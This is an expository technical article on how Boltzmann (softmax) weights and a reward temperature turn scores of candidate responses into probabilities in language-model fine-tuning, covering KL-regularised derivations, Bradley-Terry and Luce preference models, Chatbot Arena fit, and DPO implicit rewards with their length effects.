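# Boltzmann weights over candidate responses, and the temperature that scales them, in fine-tuning language models

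## The softmax weights, the temperature and why they take this form

Fine-tuning trains a language model further after its initial, general training on large amounts of text. Many fine-tuning methods start with a prompt, such as a question or an instruction, and give a numerical score to each of several complete answers. The scorer may be a reward model (a network that predicts how people would rate an answer), a second language model used as a judge, or a program that checks whether the answer is correct. Training then raises the probability of higher-scoring answers relative to lower-scoring ones.

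Each complete answer is a candidate response, and the K candidates for one prompt make up a group. For example, the public dataset UltraFeedback has about 64,000 instructions, each with four responses written by various language models and rated from 0 to 10 by GPT-4. Chen, He and colleagues (2024) used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model directly on the ratings in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*.

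Boltzmann weights convert the scores of a group of responses into probabilities that sum to one. This determines how much more probable an 8 should be than a 7, which the raw ratings alone do not. Some methods use the weights as preference probabilities, the chance that a person would pick each candidate. Others use them as a target distribution for the model to match, as reward-augmented maximum likelihood did early on.

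### The weight and its properties

If candidate i has score s_i, its Boltzmann weight is

w_i = exp(s_i/τ) / [exp(s_1/τ) + exp(s_2/τ) + … + exp(s_K/τ)]

where τ, the reward temperature, is a positive number that the person running the training chooses. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the K weights sum to one. In machine learning the usual name for this function is the softmax. Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, trace it to statistical mechanics, where Ludwig Boltzmann introduced the distribution in 1868 and J. W. Gibbs popularised it in 1902. In physics the formula gives the probability that a system is in a state of a given energy. Low energies are the more probable ones, so a candidate's score corresponds to an energy with its sign reversed.

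Most of what one needs to know about the weights follows from dividing one by another. The denominators cancel, which leaves

w_i / w_j = exp((s_i − s_j)/τ), or log(w_i / w_j) = (s_i − s_j)/τ

The log-odds of two candidates therefore equal their score gap divided by τ. A gap of τ gives the higher-scoring candidate about 2.7 times (a factor of e) the weight of the other, and a gap of 2τ gives it about 7.4 times the weight. The other candidates in the group don't affect this ratio. Adding a strong fifth candidate to a group of four shrinks all four existing weights by the same factor.

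The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change them. For example, the weights stay the same if a judge gives two extra points to every answer on an easy prompt. This also helps avoid overflow in code. With a score of 10 and τ = 0.01, the formula includes exp(1000), which is too large for ordinary floating-point numbers. Subtracting the group's highest score from every score first makes the largest exponent zero and gives the same weights.

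Multiplying every score by a constant does change the weights, because it multiplies the gaps between scores. Doubling the scores has the same effect as halving τ. Kaddour (2026), in *Target Policy Optimization*, illustrates this with the scores (1, 0, −1) and (100, 0, −100), which rank three candidates identically. With τ = 1 and no other influence on the weights, the first set gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, while the second puts almost all the weight on the top candidate. The effect of a reward temperature therefore depends on the scale of the scores. For example, τ = 1 is gentle for ratings between 0 and 1 but fairly sharp for ratings between 0 and 10.

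Take a group of four candidates with scores 8, 7, 5 and 2. Three values of τ give these weights:

| τ | Score 8 | Score 7 | Score 5 | Score 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.02 | below 0.00001 | below 0.00001 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.09 |

The softmax never reverses a ranking, so the candidates are in the same order in every row. The temperature changes how much the lower-scoring ones count. At τ = 0.25, the candidate with score 7 gets only 2 per cent of the weight, though a reader might find it nearly as good as the best one. At τ = 4, even the poor answer with score 2 gets 9 per cent.

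As τ shrinks towards zero, the gaps between scores, divided by τ, grow without limit, and all the weight goes to the top score. Candidates that tie for the top share it equally. Ties are common with a checker that returns only 1 or 0. If three of eight answers are correct, each correct answer gets a weight of one third. As τ grows very large, all the exponents approach zero and every candidate's weight approaches 1/K. According to *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a theoretical treatment of choosing among k sampled answers, a very high temperature makes the choice nearly uniform and reduces the benefit of the reward model, while a very low one can amplify any mismatch between the reward model and true quality.

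Chen and colleagues use a default of τ = 0.01 with UltraFeedback's 0-to-10 ratings. At that temperature, a response rated just a tenth of a point above another gets about 22,000 times its weight. Unless there is a tie for the top rating, nearly all the weight therefore goes to the highest-rated response, as it would in the limit τ → 0.

### Where the exponential comes from

Many functions turn scores into probabilities, but the softmax is so common mainly because it solves a problem that fine-tuning already has. The model's answers should score well, but the model should also stay close to a reference model, the frozen model from which training starts. Scorers make mistakes, and a model trained only to raise its score may lose the general quality it had at the start.

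The usual measure of closeness is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). For a trained model π and a reference model, it is

KL(π ‖ ref) = Σ π(y) log[π(y) / ref(y)]

with the sum running over all possible responses y to the prompt. It averages, over the responses that the trained model gives, the log of how much more probable each has become. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is infinite if π gives any probability to a response that the reference model could never produce. To get a feeling for the size, suppose the reference model gives four responses a probability of 1/4 each. Moving all the probability to one of them costs log 4, or about 1.39 nats.

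The problem is then to choose π so as to make

(expected score under π) − τ × KL(π ‖ ref)

as large as possible. Here τ is a price: the number of score points that one nat of departure must earn to be worth making. Jiao, Chen and Li (2025), in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance*, give a proof that needs only some rearranging. First write each score s(y) as τ log exp(s(y)/τ), which changes nothing. Both parts of the objective are now averages of logarithms under π, and they combine into

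−τ Σ π(y) log[ π(y) / (ref(y) exp(s(y)/τ)) ]

The denominator inside the logarithm is nearly a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Let Z be its sum over all responses, and let π*(y) = ref(y) exp(s(y)/τ) / Z. The objective becomes

τ log Z − τ × KL(π ‖ π*)

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best choice is π = π*, which makes the divergence zero. This model gives each response its reference probability times exp(score/τ), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Statisticians call this exponential tilting. *ExpBoN* (2026) credits the result to Csiszár (1975).

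To check this by hand, suppose that the four scored candidates are the only possible responses, that the reference model gives each a probability of 1/4, and that τ = 1. Leaving the model unchanged gives an expected score of 5.5 with no divergence penalty. Putting all the probability on the top candidate gives a score of 8 minus a penalty of 1.386, or 6.614. The Boltzmann weights give an expected score of 7.625 minus a penalty of 0.661, or 6.964, the highest of the three. At τ = 4, putting all the probability on the top candidate gives 8 minus 5.545, or 2.455, which is worse than not training at all.

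Unequal reference probabilities change the best policy. Suppose the reference model favours the worse answers, with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for the scores 8, 7, 5 and 2. The best policy at τ = 1 then gives them probabilities of about 0.53, 0.39, 0.08 and 0.005. The top answer still leads, but by less than it would with equal reference probabilities, because the reference model gave it only half the probability of the runner-up.

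The exponential thus comes from measuring distance by KL divergence, and a different penalty would give a different formula. Cotterell and colleagues discuss one alternative, the sparsemax, which picks the non-negative weights summing to one that are closest to the scores in squared distance. Applied to the four scores divided by 4, it gives 0.625, 0.375, 0 and 0, whereas the softmax gives weight to all four. They object that the sparsemax is not differentiable everywhere. That matters inside a network but matters little here, because the weights usually enter the loss as fixed numbers through which no gradient flows. The link to the KL problem seems to me the stronger reason to prefer the softmax.

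### From all possible responses to a group of K

The policy π* involves a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute. Using a group of K candidates makes the problem finite, but it also raises the question of why the Boltzmann weight contains exp(s_i/τ) and no reference probability.

Chen and colleagues explain the form of the weights with a guessing game. Someone draws one response from π* and K − 1 responses from the reference model, then shuffles them. A player sees the scores and must give the probability that candidate i came from π*. By Bayes' rule, the answer depends on the ratio of each candidate's probability under π* to its probability under the reference model. That ratio is exp(s_i/τ)/Z, which doesn't contain the reference probability, and Z cancels when the K ratios are rescaled to sum to one. The player's answer is therefore exactly the Boltzmann weight, for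 any K above one. (The formula in the paper's main text omits the temperature, but the proof in the appendix includes it.) The game assumes that the other candidates come from the reference model. In UltraFeedback they come from various models, so the weight is no longer exactly this probability.

Jiao and colleagues arrive at the same weights differently. They draw N responses from the reference model and pick one with probabilities given by the Boltzmann weights. As N grows, the distribution of the chosen response approaches π* with the same τ, provided that the scores are bounded. When N is small, the approximation can be poor. A response that the reference model produces once in a hundred attempts appears in a group of four only about 4 per cent of the time, so no weighting can select it more often than that, even if π* gives it most of the probability.

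Kaddour keeps the reference probability in the formula, so his target for candidate i is proportional to p_i exp(u_i/τ). Here p_i is the probability that the model gave the candidate when it generated the group, rescaled to sum to 1 over the K candidates, and u_i is the standardised score (the score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation). Among all distributions over the K candidates, this target maximises the expected standardised score minus τ times the KL divergence from p.

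The two formulas differ because they are used in different comparisons. Kaddour compares his target with the trained model's own probabilities over the group, so the target must include the old probabilities. Chen and colleagues compare the plain weights with a quantity built from the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's, which already accounts for the reference model. Using the plain weights as a target for the model's own probabilities trains towards a different policy, in which two answers with equal scores must become equally probable, however unlikely one of them was at the start.

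### The reward temperature and the sampling temperature

The temperature in the Boltzmann weights is easy to confuse with a language model's sampling temperature, because both divide the inputs to a softmax. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, divides these logits by the sampling temperature t, and applies a softmax to get next-token probabilities. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) gives the formula and states that a higher t makes the text more diverse, while t = 0 corresponds to always taking the most probable token.

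The sampling temperature takes effect first in a training step, when the model generates candidates. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) generated part of its candidate pool at a sampling temperature of 0.2 and the rest at 0.8, to get both conservative and varied answers, and then scored the pool with a reward model. Changing the sampling temperature would have produced different candidates, whereas a reward temperature, which the experiment did not use, would have changed only the weights on the existing ones.

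The settings interact. Jiao and colleagues' result assumes that the candidates come from the unmodified reference model. Candidates generated at t = 0.8 come from a sharpened version of that model, so weighting them by exp(s/τ) approximates a tilt of the sharpened version rather than of the original.

The weighting temperature τ and the sampling temperature t are easiest to confuse when the score s is the model's own log-probability of the whole response, because exp(s/τ) is then the response's probability raised to the power 1/τ. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that sampling at t = τ is not equivalent to this weighting, and *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short version of the argument. Sampling at temperature t raises each token's probability to the power 1/t and then rescales at every step by a factor that depends on the text so far,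 whereas weighting whole responses rescales once, by a single constant. The two agree only if the step-by-step factors multiply to the same number for every response, which in general they do not.

Sampling each token at temperature t can give different results from weighting complete responses at temperature τ, even when t = τ. Suppose a response begins with A (probability 0.4) or B (probability 0.6). A has only one continuation, while B has four equally probable ones, so each complete B response has probability 0.15. Sampling at t = 0.5 squares 0.4 and 0.6 and rescales, which lowers the probability of A to 0.31. Weighting complete responses at τ = 0.5 squares 0.4 and the four values of 0.15 and rescales, which raises the probability of A to 0.64. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the general rule that sharpening over whole responses,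 compared with sharpening token by token, favours tokens after which the rest of the text is more predictable.

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) combines both kinds of sharpening on whole responses. It raises the reference model's probability of a response to a power α and multiplies the result by exp(β × score). Changing α sharpens or flattens the reference model's distribution, and β sets how strongly the score affects the weights.

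That β is the inverse of the reward temperature, so β = 4 means τ = 0.25. *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (2025) uses the same inverse convention. Jiao and colleagues also write β, but theirs divides the score, so it is τ itself. Chen and colleagues write α for τ and keep β for the multiplier in their implicit reward, which is β times the log of the trained model's probability of a response divided by the reference model's. Kaddour writes η. Anyone copying a value from a paper into code should check whether it multiplies or divides the scores, and what range those scores had.

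## When a weight can be read as a preference probability

Suppose the weights in a group are 0.70, 0.26, 0.04 and 0.002. For 0.70 to be the share of people who would pick the first candidate, people must choose in the way that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce described in 1959, and the scores and τ must fit those people. The guessing game of Chen and colleagues gives the same weight another meaning, which involves no raters. The two interpretations give τ different meanings, and they fail in different circumstances.

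### Luce's rule, pairs and rankings

Luce's choice axiom is about what happens when some options disappear. Let P_T(i) be the chance that a person picks option i from a full set T. For any smaller set S, the axiom requires

P_S(i) = P_T(i) / (the sum of P_T(k) over all k in S)

When some options are removed, the remaining ones keep the same odds against each other. If a reader picks among four answers with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the last two are removed, the first two must have probabilities 0.57 and 0.43. Economists call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

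*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) gives the proof that choices obey Luce's axiom exactly when each option i has a positive number v_i such that the probability of choosing i from any set is v_i divided by the sum of the numbers in that set. The choices determine these numbers up to a common factor. Boltzmann weights have this form, with v_i = exp(s_i/τ). A weight is therefore a preference probability if the raters obey the axiom and each score s_i equals τ log v_i plus a constant.

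With two options, Luce's rule becomes the Bradley-Terry model. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952, though Ernst Zermelo had used it for chess in 1928. Dividing the top and bottom of w_i/(w_i + w_j) by w_i gives

P(i preferred to j) = w_i / (w_i + w_j) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)/τ)]

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score gap divided by τ. In the example, 0.70/(0.70 + 0.26) is about 0.73, which is the logistic function of 1. So the first candidate has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred to the second when only those two are compared, and a 70 per cent chance of being picked from all four.

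The model also requires odds to multiply. If raters prefer A to B by 3 to 1 and B to C by 2 to 1, they must prefer A to C by 6 to 1. Hamilton and colleagues credit I. J. Good with deriving the whole model from this requirement in 1955.

The Plackett-Luce model extends the rule to rankings. A rater picks the best candidate from the group, then the best of those left, and so on. The probability of ranking the candidates in the order 1, 2, …, K is the product, for k from 1 to K − 1, of

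exp(s_k/τ) / [exp(s_k/τ) + … + exp(s_K/τ)]

For scores of 8, 7, 5 and 2 with τ = 1, the three factors are 0.70, 0.88 and 0.95. Their product, about 0.59, is the probability that a rater ranks all four responses from highest to lowest score.

*Soft Preference Optimization* (2024) defines a language model's preference for one response over another as the probability that it produces the first, given that it produces one of the two. The method trains these pairwise probabilities to match human choices. If those choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with τ = 1, the basic version of the loss has a single minimum, where the model produces each response exactly as often as raters would pick it from all possible responses. The proof assumes that the comparisons cover every pair and that the model can represent any distribution. It also leaves out the penalty for departing from the reference model.

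### The temperature as rater noise

Luce's axiom restricts choices without explaining them. One explanation is that a rater forms a noisy impression of each candidate,

U_i = s_i + τ ε_i

and picks the highest. If the ε_i are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly the Boltzmann weights. This distribution gives a value below x with probability exp(−exp(−x)). Its curve has a single peak and a longer tail on the right, and its standard deviation is about 1.28. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, state the result for a language model's choice of its next token, where τ is the sampling temperature. The algebra is the same for a person choosing among responses.

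The proof is short if one turns the impressions into waiting times. Let T_i = exp(−U_i/τ), so that the highest impression has the shortest time. Because ε_i is Gumbel, exp(−ε_i) exceeds t with probability exp(−t). It follows that T_i exceeds t with probability exp(−a_i t), where a_i = exp(s_i/τ). Each candidate thus behaves like an alarm that goes off at random at rate a_i. The chance that alarm i goes off first is

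∫ a_i exp(−a_i t) × [the product of exp(−a_j t) over all j ≠ i] dt = a_i / (a_1 + … + a_K)

with t running from zero to infinity. The answer is the Boltzmann weight. These waiting times have no memory, so once the first alarm has gone off the others begin a fresh race, and the order in which they finish follows the Plackett-Luce model.

In this account τ measures how noisy the raters are. If two answers' scores differ by one point, raters prefer the lower-scoring one 2 per cent of the time at τ = 0.25, 27 per cent at τ = 1 and 44 per cent at τ = 4. At the default of τ = 0.01 that Chen and colleagues use, raters would prefer the lower-scoring answer only about once in 22,000 comparisons, even if the scores differed by just a tenth of a point. No panel of people is that consistent, so the weights at this setting can't be preference probabilities.

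Comparisons alone cannot determine τ, because the formulas depend only on s/τ. Multiplying every score and τ by 10 leaves every choice probability unchanged, so collecting more comparisons doesn't help. Buchanan and Foster make the same point with a factor κ that converts utility into score units, where only κ/τ affects the choices.

A value for τ can be interpreted only once the units of the score are fixed. Training a reward model with the plain Bradley-Terry formula fixes those units so that τ = 1 recovers the model's own predicted preferences. A judge's ratings from 0 to 10 have no such built-in unit, so τ has to come from fitting the ratings to observed comparisons.

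### The weight as a posterior probability

In the guessing game, a candidate's Boltzmann weight is the posterior probability (the probability after the player has seen the group) that it came from the improved policy π* rather than the reference model. Chen and colleagues prove this by starting from the probability of the whole group.

Let ν be the hidden position of the response from π*, with all K positions equally likely in advance. If ν = i, the probability of drawing the whole group is

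π*(y_i) × [the product of ref(y_j) over all j ≠ i]

Multiplying and dividing by ref(y_i) turns this into

[π*(y_i) / ref(y_i)] × [the product of ref(y_j) over all j]

The product now covers every candidate, so it is the same for each possible position. Bayes' rule divides this expression by its sum over all positions. The shared product cancels, and so does the prior probability of 1/K:

P(ν = i, given the group) = [π*(y_i)/ref(y_i)] / [the sum of π*(y_j)/ref(y_j) over all j]

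The one remaining reference probability for each candidate, ref(y), cancels because π*(y) contains it as a factor. Each ratio π*(y)/ref(y) therefore equals exp(s(y)/τ)/Z. Z then cancels too, leaving the Boltzmann weight.

The earlier example with unequal reference probabilities confirms the result. The ratios of the improved policy's probabilities to the reference model's are roughly 5.28, 1.94, 0.26 and 0.013. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.70, 0.26, 0.04 and 0.002, the same weights as with equal reference probabilities.

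This proof requires a score, a value of τ and candidates drawn as the game describes, but no assumption about human choice. Here τ sets the penalty for departing from the reference model, and whoever runs the training can choose it freely. In the preference interpretation, the raters' choices determine τ once the scale of the score is fixed. Suppose a reward model's scores match human choices at τ = 1, and someone trains with τ = 0.1. The weights are still correct posterior probabilities, for a policy that departs further from the reference model. As preference probabilities they would be overconfident, because a one-point gap would imply near-unanimity where 27 per cent of raters in fact disagree. Chen and colleagues rely on the posterior interpretation when they use the weights as labels in their InfoNCA loss.

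### Near-copies

Suppose A and B are equally good answers of different kinds, such as a short summary and a worked example, and raters split evenly between them. Now add B′, which is B with a few words changed. All three have the same score, so A's weight falls from 1/2 to 1/3. But raters who prefer short summaries have no reason to switch, so A would probably keep about half the choices while B and B′ share the rest.

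*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) traces the objection to the economist Gérard Debreu, who made it in 1960 with two recordings of the same piece of music. Later writers retold it with a red bus and a blue bus. In the Gumbel account, the independence assumption fails. A rater who happens to like B will probably like B′ for the same reasons, so the noise in the two impressions is almost identical. If it were exactly identical, A would in effect face a single competitor and still be chosen half the time.

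The distortion can be large in a training group. If a model gives seven wordings of one answer and one different answer, all with equal scores, the different answer gets a weight of 1/8. Economists often handle this with a nested logit, which groups similar options into nests so that adding an option mainly lowers the probabilities of the others in its nest.

Copies can also affect the scores themselves when a reward model learns from comparisons. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), adding near-duplicates can change the Bradley-Terry rewards of individual responses and the total probability that the trained model gives to the cluster. The paper describes a weighted training loss that avoids this, provided preferences change smoothly as responses change. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) formally defines the requirement that a reward function stay the same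 when copies are added, but notes that such a function is not necessarily desirable if the original dataset was unrepresentative.

*RLHF and IIA* (2023) argues that human preferences between texts violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In its tests, standard training algorithms behaved egregiously when queries had four responses instead of two.

None of this affects the posterior interpretation. If three candidates have equal scores, each is equally likely to be the one from π*, even if two of them look alike, so 1/3 is the correct probability for A. The extra weight on B-type answers is also correct, because if the reference model gives them twice as often as A and all the scores are equal, π* should too. The formula contains no reference probabilities and accounts for them through repeated samples, so deleting the duplicates before computing the weights would shift the target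 towards A.

This defence applies only to copies sampled from the reference model. If someone adds paraphrases by hand, or builds the group from several models' answers, the number of copies no longer reflects the reference model's probabilities.

### Cycles and raters who disagree

Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer A to B, 60 per cent prefer B to C, and 60 per cent prefer C to A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical review of preference learning, explains that such cycles arise because different attributes decide different comparisons. For example, A might beat B on accuracy, B might beat C on tone, and C might beat A on brevity.

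No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. In the Bradley-Terry model, each log-odds is a score gap divided by τ, and the gaps around a cycle must add up to zero. Here each log-odds is log 1.5, or about 0.41, and they add up to about 1.22. If each pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting scores are all equal, so the model predicts an even split for every pair, although raters are not evenly split on any. The posterior interpretation doesn't solve this problem, because it takes the score as given, and no score can represent cyclic preferences.

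Language-model judges do produce non-transitive preferences. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two judges compare answers from sets of three models, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on 4 to 8 per cent of the instructions, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's on 21 to 23 per cent. These figures include mild cases, such as a judge that firmly prefers A to B and B to C but gives A a 49 per cent chance against C. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive most often when the three models were about equally strong. Averaging its judgments over all the instructions removed the cycles between models, but a training group contains only one prompt, so this averaging does not happen there.

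Both judges are now old, and Buchanan and Foster found almost perfect transitivity when they asked more recent models to choose between investment portfolios. But their portfolios differed only in expected return and risk, which gives much less opportunity for cycles than open-ended answers do. The same models satisfied Luce's axiom less well: adding a portfolio that was clearly worse could change the strength of preference between the other two.

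Pooling raters causes a different problem. If half the raters pick A over B 90 per cent of the time and the other half pick B over A just as often, the pooled result is an even split, and A and B get equal scores, as they would if everyone were indifferent. Disagreement between the groups then looks like noise within each rater, so a τ fitted to the pooled data would overstate how unreliable individuals are. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that pairwise comparisons cannot identify such hidden types of rater, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more responses.

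Pooling can also change which response ranks highest. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) reports a result by Siththaranjan and colleagues for preferences that depend on something the learner does not observe, such as who the rater is. If the training pairs are a uniform sample, the fitted scores rank responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability of winning a comparison, and not by their average benefit to the raters.

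For example, suppose 55 raters rank three responses A, B, C and another 45 rank them B, C, A. A beats B by 55 to 45, but all 100 raters prefer B to C, so B's average win rate is 72.5 per cent, against 55 per cent for A. A reward model trained only on A and B would score A higher, and one trained on all three pairs would score B higher. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) produced this kind of reversal in a simulation of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a reward model on comparisons and then trains a language model to score well on it. The trained model almost always gave the majority's favourite when the data covered two responses, but almost always gave the other of those two when the data included a third.

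Even the Borda ranking depends on how one selects the pairs. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* studied models that predict outcomes, drawing candidates mostly from each model's own predictions. The ranking differed from the Borda count in 107 of 153 conditions.

### How well the model fits recorded votes

The largest recent test uses Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous language models' answers. Bakshi and colleagues analysed 1.8 million votes on 129 language models. For each pair, they compared the odds of one beating the other in direct contests with the odds that the Bradley-Terry model implies from their results against shared opponents. For unrelated language models, the log-odds in direct contests were 0.99 times the implied ones, very close to the ratio of 1 that Bradley-Terry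 predicts.

The Bradley-Terry model fitted less well for votes between related language models, where it understated the log-odds. The researchers estimated that the actual log-odds were 1.37 times the predicted ones for versions of one model, 1.26 times for different sizes from one generation and 1.12 times for other models from the same company. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7 per cent of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, whereas their results against other models implied 60.3 per cent. In a newer and much smaller set of votes, the corresponding multipliers were 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17.

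Shared noise would produce this pattern. When two answers share most of their features, those features cancel out in the comparison, and the few remaining differences decide it. If the noise for unrelated models is uncorrelated, a noise correlation of about 0.47 between two versions would explain the multiplier of 1.37. Votes between versions behave as if τ were about 27 per cent lower than for unrelated models, so no single τ fits both kinds of pair.

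*Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (2025) applied a formal test of fit to votes from the same site. The Thurstone model uses normal noise instead of the Bradley-Terry model's Gumbel noise, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the two usually give very similar results. The Thurstone model fitted the votes well for the top nine language models, but departures from it became statistically significant with 21 or more. A statistically significant misfit may still be small. Bakshi and colleagues' correction for related models, for instance, barely changed the order of the leaderboard.

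Votes between two answers can't show whether a copy of an answer takes votes mainly from the original, so Bakshi and colleagues ran a separate experiment with four language models as judges. The judges saw three answers to a prompt, either all from unrelated models or with two from related models. Including an answer from a model related to the original's raised the log-odds of the unrelated answer over the original by 0.10, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.05 to 0.16. If all the answers were equally good, a perfect copy would raise them by log 2, or 0.69.

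Pooling different prompts may account for part of this small effect, since related models tend to do well on the same prompts. Within single prompts, the average shift was 0.03, with an interval that included zero, though two of the four judges showed a clear effect. This smaller figure is more relevant to fine-tuning, which computes its weights within a single prompt. However, several samples from one model may resemble each other more than answers from two related models do.

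The closest evidence on samples from one model comes from human comparisons of summaries collected in 2020. Across 177,467 comparisons, Bakshi and colleagues estimated a multiplier of 1.17 for two summaries from the same model. When they fitted the training and validation data separately, the multiplier fell to 1.02 for training and 1.08 for validation. Judgments also tended to be less decisive when the summaries were more similar, which is the opposite of the pattern in Chatbot Arena. They call the result inconclusive. Until better data exist, anyone who needs the weights to be preference probabilities has good reason to check τ against comparisons between answers from the model in training, since a value that fits comparisons between different models may not fit these.

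## Choosing between implicit rewards and external scores

A candidate's score can come from outside the model being trained, for example from a reward model or a judge, or from the model's own probabilities. The second kind is easy to get once a model has been through direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). DPO trains a language model on pairs of responses, one preferred to the other, without first building a separate reward model. The trained model's probabilities then give a score for any new response.

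### The implicit reward

The KL-regularised problem has the solution π*(y) = ref(y) exp(s(y)/τ)/Z. Taking logs and solving for the score gives

s(y) = τ log[π*(y)/ref(y)] + τ log Z

DPO papers write β for this τ. The implicit reward is the first term, with the trained model π in place of π*:

r(y) = β log[π(y)/ref(y)]

Z is intractable to compute, but it depends on the prompt and the reference model, not on the candidate. The term τ log Z therefore adds the same constant to every candidate's score and cancels in the softmax.

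The earlier example with unequal reference probabilities shows this. The ratios of the best policy's probabilities to the reference model's were about 5.28, 1.94, 0.26 and 0.013. Their logs are 1.66, 0.66, −1.34 and −4.34, which are the original scores of 8, 7, 5 and 2 minus log Z (6.34).

DPO puts the implicit rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula and minimises −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where σ is the logistic function. The subtraction cancels any constant that depends only on the prompt, and with more than two candidates the constant also cancels from every factor of the Plackett-Luce formula. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function equals some model's implicit reward plus such a constant. Using implicit rewards therefore doesn't restrict how candidates for the same prompt can be scored relative to each other. But the constant is unknown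 and can differ between prompts, so an implicit reward of 2 on one prompt may describe a worse answer than a reward of 1 on another.

Some researchers use the value of an implicit reward on its own, without comparing it with another response's. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes implementations that apply the logistic function to the implicit reward of a partial solution and treat the result as the probability that a reasoning step is correct. Preference pairs don't determine the reward's additive constant, so this interpretation requires training on correct and incorrect solutions. Even with that training, the method can perform poorly. On ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical reasoning, an earlier model of this type had an average F1 score of 23.8 out of 100, or 25.4 when it scored only the current step.

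The reward temperature τ determines which of the two meanings from the previous section applies to the weights. Dividing the implicit rewards by τ = 1 gives the preference probabilities that DPO fitted. Dividing them by τ = β cancels the β and makes each weight proportional to π(y)/ref(y). Each weight is then the posterior probability that its candidate came from the trained model and the others came from the reference model. With β = 0.1, the two sets of weights can differ enormously, as the next calculation shows.

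### How length enters

A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the implicit reward is β times a sum of token-level log-ratios. Suppose two responses of 200 tokens each differ by 0.05 nats per token. That is a small difference, since it makes each token only about 5 per cent more probable relative to the reference model. Over the whole response it comes to 10 nats. With τ = 1, the odds between the two responses are then:

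- at β = 1, exp(10), or about 22,000 to 1
- at β = 0.1, exp(1), or about 2.7 to 1
- at β = 0.03, exp(0.3), or about 1.35 to 1

If the responses had 2,000 tokens, the same difference per token would give a ratio of 22,000 to 1 even at β = 0.1. A β that suits short chat answers can therefore put nearly all the weight on one candidate in tasks that need long chains of reasoning.

Length also matters within a group. If two responses both average 0.05 nats per token but one has 200 tokens and the other 400, the longer one's total is 10 nats higher. If both average −0.05 nats, the longer one's total is 10 nats lower. Without the reference model, the bias always favors shorter responses, because every extra token adds a negative log-probability.

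Unusual tokens can also dominate the sum. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a billion and the other gives it one in a trillion, that token alone contributes 6.9 nats, though neither model would normally write it. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares the next-token probabilities of two base models and suppresses this effect by multiplying each log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities. In a training group, the risk is greatest for candidates that another model wrote.

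A common way to correct for length is to divide the sum by the number of tokens. In the example above, this shrinks the gap between the 200-token responses from 10 nats to 0.05. The odds at τ = 1 become 1.05 to 1, and τ would have to be 0.05 to restore odds of 2.7 to 1. *TreeHCA* (2026), a method for training agents that act over many turns, uses the average log-probability per token of a known correct answer.

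If all the candidates have the same length, dividing their scores by that length only rescales them, and a different τ undoes the change. If the lengths differ, the division can reverse a ranking. A 100-token response at 0.08 nats per token has a total of 8, while a 200-token response at 0.05 has a total of 10, so the first ranks higher by mean and the second by sum.

The mean also loses the connection to the KL problem. The derivation requires a ratio of two probabilities of the same response. The exponential of the sum is that ratio, but the exponential of the mean is only a typical ratio per token. Averaging makes a serious error in one place count for less as well. A wrong number that lowers the sum by 8 nats lowers the mean of a 200-token answer by just 0.04, which a few predictable phrases could offset.

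### External scores and their units

The softmax at τ = 1 treats score gaps as log-odds, so the important thing to know about an external score is its unit.

Reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss produce outputs in the right unit for preference probabilities, so the outputs can go into the exponential without rescaling if that is what the weights should represent. The same is true of implicit rewards if β has the value used in DPO training. In both cases, the unit is right only if the learned preferences are accurate, and reward models often get preferences wrong. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of diverse preferences, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B chose correctly in 70.0 per cent of pairs but found the best response in a larger group only 49.2 per cent of the time. *AutoRule* (2025) cites evidence that reward models overfit to length, and an experiment in which training for length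 alone did about as well as training on a learned reward.

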